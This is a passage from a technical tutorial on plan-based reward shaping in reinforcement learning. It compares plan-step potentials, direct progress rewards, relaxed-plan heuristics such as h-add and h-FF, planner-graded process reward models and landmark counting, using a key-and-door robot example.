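With γ = 0.99, the agent has about 68 steps to reach the next subgoal after moving from plan step 1 to step 2, but only 9 after moving from step 9 to step 10, and 4 after moving from step 19 to step 20. If it takes longer, the shaping rewards it has received since just before the last subgoal add up to a negative total. If its value table starts at zero, untried actions then look better than advancing, and the agent tends to avoid the later part of the plan. In the key-and-door task, the shortest limit is about 28 steps,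 after the robot unlocks the door, so linear growth in the potential is adequate there.

Multiplying all the potentials by a constant does not help, because the allowance depends only on the ratio Φᵢ / Φᵢ₊₁. For the allowance to be the same at every subgoal, each potential must be the same multiple b of the one before, which means exponential growth. Müller and colleagues also require that the reward for entering the goal stay positive or zero after shaping, so no potential may exceed the goal reward R. With |P| for the number of steps in the plan, both requirements give

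Φ(s) = R · b^step(s) / b^|P|,

and zero in terminal states. Here step(s) is the furthest plan step reached so far, so the agent's state has to include it. The allowance is now log_γ(1/b) − 1 throughout the plan. Müller and colleagues use b = 32, which gives about 344 steps after every subgoal. The base must be larger than 1/γ, here about 1.01, or even an immediate advance earns nothing. In their experiments, which used deliberately faulty plans, the exponential version learned long tasks on which the linear one failed almost completely.

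The drawback is that the early rewards become tiny. In a plan of twenty steps with b = 32 and a goal reward of 1, the starting potential is about 10⁻³⁰, and completing the first step earns about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹. A table that starts at exactly zero can still be used to rank actions by such small numbers, and the 2023 experiments used tables. A neural network starts with random errors that are far larger. Müller and Kudenko used base 32 with a neural network in 2025 on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. However, their exponent ran only from 0 to 1, so the largest potential was 32 times the smallest.

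A smaller base can avoid most of this. If an inexperienced agent needs about N steps to get from one subgoal to the next, b = γ^−(N+1) is large enough to keep the total from turning negative. For N = 50 and γ = 0.99, b is about 1.67. Over twenty plan steps, the potential grows by a factor of about 28,000, compared with 10³⁰ for base 32.

### Paying for progress directly

Potential-based shaping later subtracts the reward it adds, whatever the scale of the potential. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, argue that this cancellation slows learning. In their smallest example, an agent in a corridor has to move right and grab a flag. It has made two practice runs, one entirely to the left and one entirely to the right, where it walked past the flag without grabbing it. With a potential, the reward for reaching the flag's position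 and the penalty for leaving it cancel, so the value estimates at the start do not favour either direction. If the agent instead receives 0.5 for being at the flag's position, with nothing subtracted afterwards, the estimates favour going right.

A direct reward of this kind can change the best policy. Schubert and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee, which covers only where the agent ends up. They define the optimal final volume as the smallest set of states that an optimally controlled process is certain to be in from some finite time onwards. They call a shaped reward final-volume-preserving if an agent that is optimal for it ends up inside the optimal final volume of the original task. Such an agent may take a different route, but it still reaches the states the designer wanted and stays in them.

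Their main theorem concerns tasks that pay 1 on every step the agent spends in a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The new reward must still pay 1 in the goal region, and may pay anything up to some limit Δ < 1 outside it. An agent that never enters the goal region earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). One that goes straight there, arriving at step t₀, and stays earns at least γ^(t₀−1)/(1 − γ). The second amount is larger whenever

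γ > Δ^(1/(t₀−1)),

so a high enough discount factor always preserves the final volume.

In the key-and-door task, suppose the robot receives 1 for every step in C with the key, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for every step that ends in s1, s2, s3 or s4. The bound requires a discount factor γ above 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 0.80. With γ = 0.99, waiting at the unlocked door forever gives a discounted return of 40, and going straight to C from the start gives at least 96. This works only because the robot keeps receiving reward at the goal. If the episode ended on arrival with a single reward of 1, the robot would do far better by staying at the door.

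With the same numbers, rewarding progress along the plan can change the robot's route. Suppose a shortcut reaches C in four actions through states that are off the plan and give no reward. Over the first five steps, the shortcut earns 1.93 and the five-action plan earns 1.94, and from then on both earn 1 per step. The robot therefore prefers the plan, although the original task favours the shortcut.

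Schubert and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In the main task, a robot had to push a box to within 0.1 units of a target on a table 3 units wide, and one movement in ten was random. The researchers had made the plan by hand with a noise-free model, so the robot could not simply execute it. They rewarded each state outside the goal according to the nearest point on the plan, with

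½ · (k + 1)/L · exp(−d²/2σ²),

where k is the index of that point, counted from zero, L the number of points in the plan, d the distance to the point and σ = 0.2. The reward thus rises as the robot gets further along the plan or closer to it. They trained 40 agents with each kind of reward, and counted an agent as consistently successful when the box's average final distance from the target, over 30 test episodes, was below 0.1.

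Some agents with the direct reward met this standard after about 300 episodes, or 45,000 environment steps. None of the agents with a potential or without shaping met it within 1,500 episodes. In an easier pushing task, most agents with the direct reward succeeded, but only one of the 40 with a potential did. In two tasks that required picking up a disk and placing it elsewhere, only agents with the direct reward succeeded. Most of these experiments used DDPG, a neural-network method for continuous movements. With PPO, another common learning algorithm, the direct reward had a small advantage on a simple pushing task and a large one on a harder task.

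The gain may partly reflect a poor match between the potential and the goal reward. For the comparison, Schubert and colleagues multiplied their plan function by 50, so the potential reached 25 at the end of the plan. With their discount factor of 0.9, a robot that had pushed the box to the plan's last point and stayed there received 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 per step, while one far from the plan received about 0. This shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it gives an untrained agent a misleading signal exactly where it should stay. The conditions that Müller and Kudenko later worked out aim to prevent such mismatches, and a smaller potential might have narrowed the gap. The theorem's bound also covers little of the experiment. For Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it holds only for tasks that take about seven steps. A looser bound applies when the agent can reach a higher reward every few steps, and the pushing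 task probably relies on that.

Potential-based shaping did better in a more recent comparison. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) replaces the plan with the judgements of a model that reads images and text. The model picks which of two camera images it judges closer to the goal, and a second network learns a progress score from these choices. The researchers either mapped the score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, or used it directly as an additional reward. In five simulated manipulation tasks, the model's choices were right between 55% and 75% of the time. The direct reward did about as well as the potential in two of these tasks and interfered with learning in the other three, where it could lead agents to settle on poor policies. In two further tasks, the model's choices were no better than chance,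 but agents trained with the potential still did no worse than the agent without shaping.

The two results are compatible. A direct reward gives the agent all of the guidance, including its errors, and Schubert and colleagues' plan was roughly right, while the 2026 scores were often wrong.

### Several agents with one plan or several

The guarantee for potentials also becomes weaker when several agents learn in the same environment. The usual aim is then a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, even if the potential varies over time. But a task can have several equilibria of different quality, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. A plan can therefore make the final result better or worse, as well as speed up learning.

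Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), studied this with two agents in a similar flag maze. Each agent learned separately with SARSA and observed only its own position and its own flags. Once both reached the goal, each received 100 times the total number of flags the two had collected. In one version, a planner divided the six flags between them in a joint plan. In the other, each agent had its own plan to collect all six, as if it were alone. The researchers scaled the potentials to reach 600, the largest possible reward, at the end of a plan.

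Over 30 repetitions, agents with the joint plan consistently collected all six flags and had significantly higher discounted returns than all the agents without it. Agents with any kind of shaping did better than agents with none. When the agents had individual plans, one typically went straight to the goal and left the other to collect everything. The team still collected all the flags, but later.

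Devlin and Kudenko then tried to resolve the conflict between individual plans without letting the agents communicate. Rewarding each agent only for its own flags made the idle agent active again, but the team no longer collected all six. Starting every table entry at 600 made the agents explore more, and they sometimes found the division of labour in the joint plan. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064), and with twelve flags training took so long that the researchers completed only one run. Giving each agent a plan for only four or five flags reduced the conflict and improved learning, but drawing up such plans requires some of the coordination that individual planning was supposed to avoid.

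Adding a third agent made the problem easier for agents with individual plans. With twelve flags and three starting positions, most flags were clearly closest to one agent, and the agents learned to divide them sensibly by themselves. Unshaped agents did worse than before.

### Choosing a method

It makes sense to train an unshaped agent first, preferably with a learner that reuses its experience, since DynaQ collected most of the flags without shaping. Other recent results also give reason for caution. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used PPO to compare nine reward designs on problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Agents shaped with a potential computed from a planning heuristic solved 41.6% of the problems, and agents rewarded only at the end solved 40.4%. The shaped agents did better in some domains, such as stacking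 blocks (70% against 63%), and slightly worse in others. Their potential was not based on plan steps, and the reward at the end gave partial credit for each goal fact achieved, so it was less sparse than the reward in the key-and-door task. Shuhailo and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the setting they tested.

If the unshaped agent rarely or never reaches the goal, a plan-step potential scaled to stay below the goal reward is a good first choice. The designer can calculate the allowance after the last few subgoals and compare it with the time an untrained agent needs to get from one subgoal to the next. If the allowance is too short, exponential growth with the smallest sufficient base is better than linear growth. If the learner needs many repetitions and the designer trusts the path, a single path is probably better than a potential that rises along every route.

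A direct reward is worth trying when an agent still learns too slowly with a well-scaled potential. It suits tasks such as holding a box at a target, where the agent can keep receiving reward at the goal and the designer cares little about the route. It is unsuitable for tasks that end on arrival, like the original key-and-door task, or those where the progress signal is often wrong. For a team, a joint plan is better if the agents can share their goals and abilities. If they can't, individual plans are still worth using, since they outperformed unshaped learning in all of Devlin and Kudenko's experiments.

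## Rewarding a fall in a relaxed-plan heuristic

A plan-step potential comes from a single path, so the designer needs an extra rule for states off that path. A planning heuristic h covers those states too, because it estimates the number of actions remaining before the goal from any state of the symbolic model. With Φ(s) = −h(s), the agent gains reward whenever an action lowers the estimate, whichever route it takes.

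Planners already use such functions to decide which states to explore first. Most of these functions rely on the same simplification of the task. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) reports that 12 of the 13 planners that competed in 2004 without aiming for shortest plans used it.

### Planning without delete effects

The delete relaxation of a task keeps the facts, the start, the goal and the preconditions, and empties every delete list. Actions can then make facts true but never false. In the relaxed key-and-door task, the robot is in both rooms after it goes from B to A, and the door is both locked and unlocked after the robot turns the key.

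A plan for this simplified task is called a relaxed plan. It is easy to find because facts only accumulate and no action can spoil a later one. A program applies every action whose preconditions hold, adds the resulting facts, and repeats until all the goal facts have appeared or no new facts appear. Every round before the last makes at least one new action applicable, so there can't be more rounds than actions. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that this procedure, including extracting a plan, takes polynomial time. Planning with delete effects is PSPACE-complete, so it has no comparable general method.

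The shortest relaxed plan is much harder to find. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) notes that set covering reduces to this problem. Suppose a task has thirty goal facts, and each action adds a few of them and has no preconditions. The shortest relaxed plan is then the smallest set of actions that covers all thirty facts, and finding it is NP-hard.

h⁺(s) is the length of the shortest relaxed plan from state s. Any real plan also works in the relaxation, so h⁺ never exceeds the true distance. Computing h⁺ is slow, so planners use approximations.

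### Four ways to estimate the distance

Two of the approximations start from the cost g(p) of making a single fact p true from the current state s:

g(p) = 0 if p is in s, and otherwise g(p) = min [1 + g(pre(o))],

where the minimum runs over all actions o that add p. A fact that no sequence of actions can produce has infinite cost. The formula also needs a cost for a set of facts, since an action can have several preconditions. Bonet and Geffner consider two choices:

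- h-max takes the cost of the most expensive fact in the set. It never overestimates the true distance, but it ignores everything except the hardest fact.
- h-add takes the sum of the costs. It includes every fact, but it counts an action twice when two facts depend on it, so it can overestimate.

In both cases the heuristic value of s is the cost of the set of goal facts. To find the costs, a program starts every fact in s at 0 and every other fact at infinity, then applies the formula until no cost changes. This is essentially a shortest-path algorithm.

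Hoffmann and Nebel avoid double counting by extracting an explicit relaxed plan. Their heuristic, h-FF, takes its name from their planner, FF:

1. Build layers of facts. Layer 0 is the current state, and each later layer adds whatever the actions applicable in the previous one can produce. Stop when every goal fact has appeared.
2. Put each goal fact on a to-do list for the layer where it first appeared.
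3. Go backwards from the last layer. For each fact on the list, select an action that adds it and that first became applicable one layer earlier. If there are several, take the one whose preconditions appeared earliest.
4. Put the preconditions of the selected action on the lists for their own layers, apart from those already true in the current state. Skip facts that a selected action already supplies.
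5. Count the selected actions.

In s0, the successive layers add at-A, has-key, unlocked and at-C. Working backwards from the goal, we find that at-C requires "go to C", which requires the door to be unlocked. Unlocking it requires the key, taking the key requires being in A, and being in A requires "go to A". The goal also includes has-key, but "take key" is already in the plan, so h-FF is 4. h-add is 6, the sum of 4 for at-C and 2 for has-key, because it counts going to A and taking the key once for each goal fact. h-max is 4, the larger of the two costs.

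| State | True distance | h⁺ and h-FF | h-max | h-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0: in B, key in A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| s1: in A, key in A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| s2: in A with the key | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| s3: in B with the key | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s4: in B, door unlocked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s5: in C with the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off the plan: in A with the key, door unlocked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here h-FF equals h⁺ because only one action adds each fact. In larger tasks, where several actions may add the same fact, the procedure may pick one that makes the relaxed plan longer than necessary. The h-FF value can then exceed even the true distance.

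All four heuristics give the off-plan state its correct distance, whereas the plan-step method had to derive that state's potential from the agent's history. A designer could compute the true distances by search here because only seven states are reachable. The heuristics are useful when the model has too many states to list.

### A first move that earns nothing

With Φ = −h⁺ and γ = 0.99, the first two correct moves earn

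0.99 × (−4) + 4 = 0.04 and 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03.

The next two earn 1.02 and 1.01, and the last earns 1 plus the goal reward. The 0.04 for walking to A does not encourage that move, because the robot also earns 0.04 by standing still in B.

In s0, the relaxed plan is to go to A, take the key, unlock the door and go to C. It doesn't include going back to B, because at-B stays true in the relaxed problem after the robot moves to A. Once the robot has actually moved to A, at-B is false, so the new relaxed plan must include "go to B". The move removes one action from the relaxed plan and adds another, so the estimate stays at 4.

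At the level of motor commands, the potential is constant across all 25 cells of room B and all 25 of room A, so the shaping doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones until the robot has crossed both rooms and grasped the key. The plan-step potential would have rewarded the robot for reaching A, so this simpler method gives better early guidance in this task.

h-max is flat one step later. In s1, taking the key and walking back to B each cost 1, and h-max takes only the larger of the two costs. After the robot takes the key, the walk still costs 1, so the estimate doesn't change. Since any bounded function of the state can serve as a potential, a designer could add the two heuristics together. The sum is 8, 7, 6, 4, 2, 0 along the plan and falls at every step. This works here because the flat stretches don't overlap, which need not hold in another task.

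### Flat stretches and wrong directions in other tasks

Hoffmann studied how h⁺ behaves in 30 standard planning domains, which are families of problems that share the same kinds of actions. He calls a flat region a bench. In a local minimum, the estimate has to rise before it can fall below its current value.

In 13 of the domains, there are no local minima. In 12, a state with a lower estimate is always within a fixed number of actions, however large the problem. One of these is Logistics, in which trucks and aircraft deliver packages. A vehicle may have to leave a place and later return, which produces the same flat step as the walk to room A, but no state on the bench is more than one action from an exit. However, a learner may need hundreds of small movements to carry out a single symbolic action.

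The Tower of Hanoi has no local minima either, but its benches are very large. There, h⁺ is the number of discs that are not yet in their final position. With ten discs, the first 511 moves of the shortest solution leave h⁺ unchanged, so shaping with it would give the agent almost no help during the part of the task where it needs help most.

Stacking blocks with a robot arm is worse, because h⁺ can increase after a correct move. In one of Hoffmann's examples, the arm holds block C, and block B stands on block A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The correct move is to put C down so that the arm can move B. In the relaxation, the arm can place C on B immediately and still lift B afterwards, because the top of B stays clear. The shortest relaxed plan therefore has three actions before the correct move and four after it.

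With Φ = −h⁺ and γ = 0.99, the agent receives 3 − 3.96 = −0.96 for putting C down and 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 for placing it on B, a move it will have to undo. Policy invariance still holds, so the correct solution remains the best one over the whole episode, but the agent has to discover this while the shaping reward favors the wrong move. Hoffmann proved that such detours can be arbitrarily long, because h⁺ rises while the arm takes apart a whole tower that has to be rebuilt on a new base.

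A relaxed plan can also exist where no real plan does, as happens in six of the domains. In one of them, Mystery, driving uses up fuel at each location, but in the relaxation the fuel never runs out. A truck that has wasted its fuel can therefore be stranded while h⁺ still indicates that the goal is close. Shaping with that estimate could lead an agent into a dead end and give it no sign afterwards that it is stuck.

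### Dead ends and discounting

Gehring, Asai and colleagues used h-add and h-FF as potentials for training neural networks in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021). Their reward is −1 for every action until the agent reaches the goal. They identified two problems with setting Φ = −h.

One problem is that h can be infinite. Suppose the robot can throw the key down a stairwell. No action then adds has-key, so every heuristic in the table becomes infinite, and a neural network can't learn from an infinite reward.

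The other is that planners add up action costs without discounting them, whereas the learner discounts. From a state 100 actions from the goal, the best possible return with γ = 0.99 is

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹) = −(1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) ≈ −63.4,

so a potential of −100 is wrong even though the distance is exactly right. Gehring and colleagues therefore replace h with

h_γ = (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ)

and use Φ = −h_γ. The sum behind this formula has h terms, with exponents from 0 to h − 1. The paper prints exponents from 1 to h, which would multiply the result by an extra γ and give 62.8. The closed formula in the paper is correct.

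With the undiscounted heuristic, an agent that stands still at distance h earns −1 + (1 − γ)h. This is zero at a distance of 100 and +2 at 300, so an untrained agent far from the goal is rewarded for doing nothing. With the corrected heuristic h_γ, standing still earns −γ^h, which is always negative, and a step that lowers h by one earns exactly 0. The network then has to learn only the difference between the optimal value function and the potential, which is zero if the heuristic is perfect.

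The formula also handles dead ends. When h is infinite, γ^h is zero and h_γ is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. This is the correct discounted total for a penalty of 1 per action forever. An implementation that ends an episode at a dead end should therefore include the remaining penalty. Otherwise, the agent can lower its total penalty by reaching a dead end quickly.

The key-and-door task has no step penalty and gives a reward of 1 at the goal, so its optimal value at distance h is γ^(h−1). The matching potential is Φ = γ^(h−1), with Φ = 0 at the goal. It stays between 0 and 1, the range that Müller and Kudenko's bounds require for this task, and is 0 at dead ends. But it gives weak guidance, because the shaping penalty for standing still is at most 0.01 per step.

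Another way to remove the mismatch is not to discount. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) does this for temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap. With γ = 1 and its "counting reward", the learned value function corresponds directly to the distance estimate that the planner needs. The method relies on a tree-shaped state space, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. In classical planning, a robot can walk between A and B forever, and its total cost then has no limit.

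### What happened in eight planning domains

Unlike the robot example, the experiment by Gehring and colleagues aimed to train a network to serve as a planner's heuristic. The agent trained inside the symbolic model, on many small problems from one domain. The planner was then tested with this heuristic on larger problems from the same domain. It used greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate found so far, and could evaluate up to 100,000 states per problem.

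The researchers trained 20 networks for each type of shaping in each of eight domains. Each of the 20 had a different random seed and trained for 50,000 steps. The networks were Neural Logic Machines, which accept problems with any number of objects. In the blocks domain, for example, training problems had 2 to 6 blocks and test problems had 10 to 50.

Shaping helped the agents reach the goal much more often during training. In blocks, they reached it 362 times on average without shaping, 527 times with h-add and 621 times with h-FF. In logistics, the figures were 93, 502 and 488. The one exception was h-add in visitall, where a robot has to visit a set of grid cells. Agents there reached the goal 211 times without shaping, 198 times with h-add and 350 times with h-FF.

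The table shows how many test problems the planner solved. "Raw" means the planner used the heuristic without training, and the other columns give averages over the 20 networks.

| Domain | Test problems | Raw h-add | Trained with h-add | Raw h-FF | Trained with h-FF | Trained without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 250 | 126 | 186.6 | 87 | 104 | 73.1 |
| Ferry | 250 | 138 | 233.9 | 250 | 250 | 40.4 |
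| Gripper | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 47.5 |
| Logistics | 250 | 106 | 54.1 | 243 | 79.8 | 0 |
| Miconic | 442 | 442 | 442 | 442 | 440.8 | 143.3 |
| Parking | 700 | 607 | 619 | 700 | 696.9 | 0.9 |
| Satellite | 250 | 249 | 233.3 | 222 | 163.2 | 26.5 |
| Visitall | 252 | 252 | 251.9 | 252 | 252 | 207.6 |

Networks trained with shaping beat those trained without it in every domain, often by a wide margin. This is the important comparison for someone who has to train an agent anyway.

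Training had mixed results compared with using the heuristic alone. It gave clear gains in blocks and, with h-add, in ferry. The gain in parking, from 607 to 619, is smaller than its standard error of 32.4. In gripper, miconic and visitall, the raw heuristics already solved every problem, so training could not increase the number solved, although the best networks often needed fewer state evaluations. In logistics and satellite, training made the planner worse with both heuristics. With h-FF, the number of solved problems fell from 243 to 79.8 in logistics and from 222 to 163.2 in satellite.

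A graph neural network from earlier work also did well in blocks without shaping. Gehring and colleagues retrained it on the same problems, and it solved 208 of the 250, more than either shaped version solved on average. The networks shaped with h-FF solved more than it did in the other seven domains.

The study provides little evidence about the two corrections to the potential. It used a discount factor of 0.999999, which turns a distance of 100 into 99.995, so discounting the heuristic made almost no difference. Dead ends were rare or absent, because Hoffmann had proved that solvable problems in at least six of the eight domains contain none. The argument for both corrections is mathematical and matters more at the usual discount factors of 0.99 or lower.

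### What separates the gains from the losses

Hoffmann's analysis explains some of the pattern. Blocks has deep local minima under h⁺, so the raw heuristics often mislead the planner there, and a network that learns to correct them can improve on them considerably. Logistics and satellite have no deep minima, and raw h-FF already solved most of their problems.

This explains a lack of gains but not large losses. Ferry and gripper are also easy under h⁺, and training did no damage there. In logistics, raw h-add solved only 106 of 250 problems, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet training halved the number solved.

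Another possible cause is the depth of the networks. Gehring and colleagues used six layers in most domains but only four in logistics and satellite, because larger networks did not fit in GPU memory. These were the only two domains where training did harm. A network with fewer layers can combine fewer facts in sequence, so it may be unable to express the correction that a large problem needs. The experiment can't separate this explanation from others, because Gehring and colleagues did not test both depths in any domain.

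The test problems were also much larger than the training problems. In satellite, where spacecraft point instruments at targets, training problems had 15 to 39 objects and test problems had 69 to 246. Shaping sped up training in both domains, so the failure probably comes from transferring what was learned on small problems to large ones. An error that is harmless with ten objects can misdirect a search with a hundred. But size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the test problems in blocks were larger by a similar ratio.

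Chance also had a large effect on the results. The best of the 20 logistics networks trained with h-FF solved 189 problems, more than twice the average. Anyone who repeats this work should train several networks and test them on problems of the intended size before replacing the raw heuristic.

More recent results suggest that shaping helps less when the original reward already contains some information about progress. Shuhailo and colleagues found that a heuristic potential brought only a slight overall gain, but their unshaped agents already received partial credit for goal facts, whereas those of Gehring and colleagues received −1 for every action.

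A heuristic potential also rises along many routes, as did the potential that may have led SARSA to spread its attempts too thinly in the flag maze. Gehring and colleagues' networks were less exposed to this problem because, like DynaQ, they learned repeatedly from stored experience.

### The cost of computing the estimate

A plan-step potential needs one run of the planner before training. A heuristic needs a new calculation for each new symbolic state, because it is computed from the facts that are true in that state. Bonet and Geffner's planners recomputed h-add from scratch in every new state and stored the results to avoid repeating the calculation for states they had already seen.

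Storage is even more useful in plan-based shaping, because many environment states have the same label. The key-and-door robot has 300 combinations of cell, key and door but only seven symbolic states, so its program needs only seven calculations in total. After each movement, the program can look up the label and reuse the stored value. Even without storage, it computes only one new value per step, because it computed the potential of the state the robot is leaving on the previous step.

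Computation time becomes a serious problem when the symbolic model is large and labels rarely repeat. Hoffmann and Nebel's implementation keeps a counter for each action and raises it whenever another precondition becomes true, so it does not have to search the whole list of actions in each round. It may still have to process most actions for every state. In the logistics example with 45 million concrete "load" actions, this would be far too slow to do at every training step.

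Whether the calculation takes too long also depends on the environment. A physical robot that takes a second to move has plenty of time for it, but in a simulator that runs thousands of steps per second, it may take longer than everything else combined. In that case the designer could use a single plan or a count of landmarks, which takes less computation per state. Errors in the model still affect all of these methods.

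### Planner-graded steps for language models

Planners can also supply rewards for reasoning in text. A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a language model's reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward scores only the final answer. Training one requires many examples of good and bad steps, which are slow and expensive for people to label.

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, had a planner produce the grades. They generated 14,714 problems in 11 planning domains and translated individual actions into English. To judge an action, their program applies it and runs an optimal planner from the resulting state. The search uses a heuristic that never overestimates, so the planner finds a shortest plan whenever one exists. The grades are:

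| Type of action | Grade |
|---|---|
| Its preconditions are false | 0 |
| It leads to a state from which the goal is unreachable | 0.25 |
| The best plan afterwards has to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| It is valid but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| It belongs to a shortest plan | 1 |

When the key-and-door robot is in A without the key, taking the key would get 1, returning to B would get 0.5, and trying to unlock the door would get 0. The full dataset contains about a million graded steps.

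Pisano and Navigli added these data to existing training sets for graders, most of which come from mathematics. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first error in a mathematical solution, scores improved by an average of 13.4% relative to each grader's starting score. Most of that average comes from the weakest grader, which went from 30.4 to 44.0. Two others gained about two points each, and the strongest went only from 73.5 to 73.6. On PRMBench, another test of step grading, the average gain was 8.0%.

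The strongest grader benefited more outside mathematics. Its average score on questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic rose from 28.2 to 31.8. On a planning domain the researchers kept out of training, it rose from 17.3 to 90.3. The added data also made this grader somewhat stricter. On the hardest mathematics problems, it found slightly more of the errors (57.6%, up from 55.2%) but accepted fewer of the correct solutions (78.8%, down from 83.0%).

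These experiments measured how well the graders judge existing solutions. They did not use the graders to train a language model that writes solutions, so they do not show whether planner-made grades reduce the number of attempts such a model needs.

Adding up the grades as rewards would be a mistake because they are not differences of a potential, so policy invariance does not apply. In the key-and-door task, the robot would receive 1 for going to A and 0.5 for returning to B without the key. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted total of about 75, whereas the five-action plan gives 4.9, plus less than 1 for reaching the goal. To avoid this, the shaping can use the length of the shortest plan from each state, which the planner already computes. This length is an exact distance to the goal, and its discounted negative can serve as a potential. The endless loop and the five-action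 plan then both receive about 4.9 from shaping, and only the plan also receives the goal reward.

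## Finding landmarks and counting them as progress

A program can do most of the computation for landmarks before training, unlike for a relaxed-plan heuristic. It first finds the facts that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task, and during training it only tracks which of them the agent has achieved.

### Kinds of landmarks and orderings

Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004) point out in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* that every start fact and every goal fact is trivially a landmark. The start facts of the key-and-door task give no guidance because they are already true. Four landmarks remain: at-A, has-key, unlocked and at-C.

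An action landmark is an action that occurs in every plan. All five actions of the key-and-door task are action landmarks. A disjunctive landmark is a set of facts, at least one of which must become true. For example, if either of two keys could open the door and the robot only had to reach C, holding the first key would not be a landmark, nor would holding the second, but "holding the first key or the second" would be a disjunctive landmark.

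Landmarks often have to come in a certain order. The table follows the definitions in *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010), which describes a planner that won its track of the 2008 International Planning Competition.

| Ordering of X before Y | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | X is true at some time before Y | at-A before unlocked |
| Necessary | X is true immediately before Y, every time Y becomes true | has-key before unlocked |
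| Greedy-necessary | X is true immediately before Y, the first time Y becomes true | package in the truck before package at the airport |
| Reasonable | A plan that achieves Y first must undo Y and achieve it again | box in the truck before truck at the airport |

The package may return to the airport later by plane, so the ordering holds only for its first arrival. Every plan obeys the first three kinds of ordering, but a plan may break a reasonable ordering. In the Tower of Hanoi, nearly every pair of goal facts has a reasonable ordering, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that enforcing these orderings would rule out every solution.

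### Testing whether a fact is a landmark

A fact that is false at the start is a landmark exactly when removing every action that adds it leaves a task with no plan. *Landmarks* (Karpas and Richter, 2017) uses this equivalence to show that recognizing landmarks is as hard as planning.

Conversely, a program that could always recognize landmarks could decide whether any planning task is solvable. It would add a detour of two new actions to the task. The first makes a new fact X true, and the second requires X and makes all the goal facts true at once. X is then a landmark exactly when the original task has no plan. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that recognizing landmarks is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether an ordering holds.

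The delete relaxation gives a fast, sound but incomplete test for whether a fact X is a landmark. The program removes every action that adds X, empties all the delete lists, and checks whether the goal facts are still reachable. If they are not reachable even in this easier task, X is a landmark. To test has-key, the program removes "take key". In the relaxed task, the robot can still get to A but can't unlock the door, so has-key is a landmark.

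The test can miss landmarks that depend on delete effects. Suppose the passage from B to A is one-way, and the robot can return to B only through a hall. Every real plan then goes through the hall, so visiting the hall is a landmark. The test misses it because at-B stays true in the relaxation after the robot leaves B, so the robot can unlock the door without entering the hall.

Hoffmann and colleagues use the test to check candidate landmarks. Their program works backwards from the goal. For each landmark, it finds the earliest actions that could achieve it and lists the preconditions they all share as new candidates. These can be false, as in one of their examples, where a traveller can reach a city in two moves through one town or in three moves through two others. The program lists the town on the shorter route, then discards it because the city can be reached without it. A designer can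 use the same test to check subgoals taken from a single plan.

### Finding all the relaxed landmarks together

Testing facts one at a time repeats a lot of work. In 2003, Zhu and Givan proposed passing information about necessary earlier facts forward through the relaxed planning graph, the layers of facts that h-FF also uses. Keyder, Richter and Helmert (2010) report in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs* that a simple procedure of this kind finds all the causal landmarks of the relaxed task in polynomial time. A causal landmark is one that some action in every plan requires as a precondition, which excludes side effects that no later action uses.

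The procedure keeps a set for each fact, listing what must be true before or when that fact becomes true:

1. Give each start fact a set that contains only itself. The other facts have no set yet.
2. For each action whose preconditions all have sets, take the union of those sets. The action requires all its preconditions, so it also requires everything that any of them requires.
3. For each fact the action adds, put that fact into a copy of the union. If the fact had no set before, this becomes its set. Otherwise, keep only the members that the old and new sets share, because a plan could use either action.
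4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no set changes.
5. Take the union of the sets of all the goal facts.

In the key-and-door task, each round adds one fact. The last column leaves out the start facts.

| Round | Action | New fact | Its set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to A | at-A | at-A |
| 2 | take key | has-key | at-A, has-key |
| 3 | unlock | unlocked | at-A, has-key, unlocked |
| 4 | go to C | at-C | at-A, has-key, unlocked, at-C |

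The goal facts are at-C and has-key, so the union contains all four landmarks. The procedure found them in the order at-A, has-key, unlocked, at-C.

Step 3 matters when there is more than one way to achieve a fact. Suppose the model includes a spare key hanging beside the door in B. In the first round, has-key gets a set without at-A, because the robot can take the spare key without leaving B. When "take key" becomes applicable in the second round, its set contains at-A, but the two sets do not share that fact, so only has-key, unlocked and at-C remain as landmarks.

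### Counting the landmarks that remain

The simplest measure of progress is the number of landmarks the agent has not yet achieved. Along the plan, this count is 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0. The count does not rise when the agent undoes progress. If a robot walks to A and returns without the key, its count stays at 3, although the robot is back where it started.

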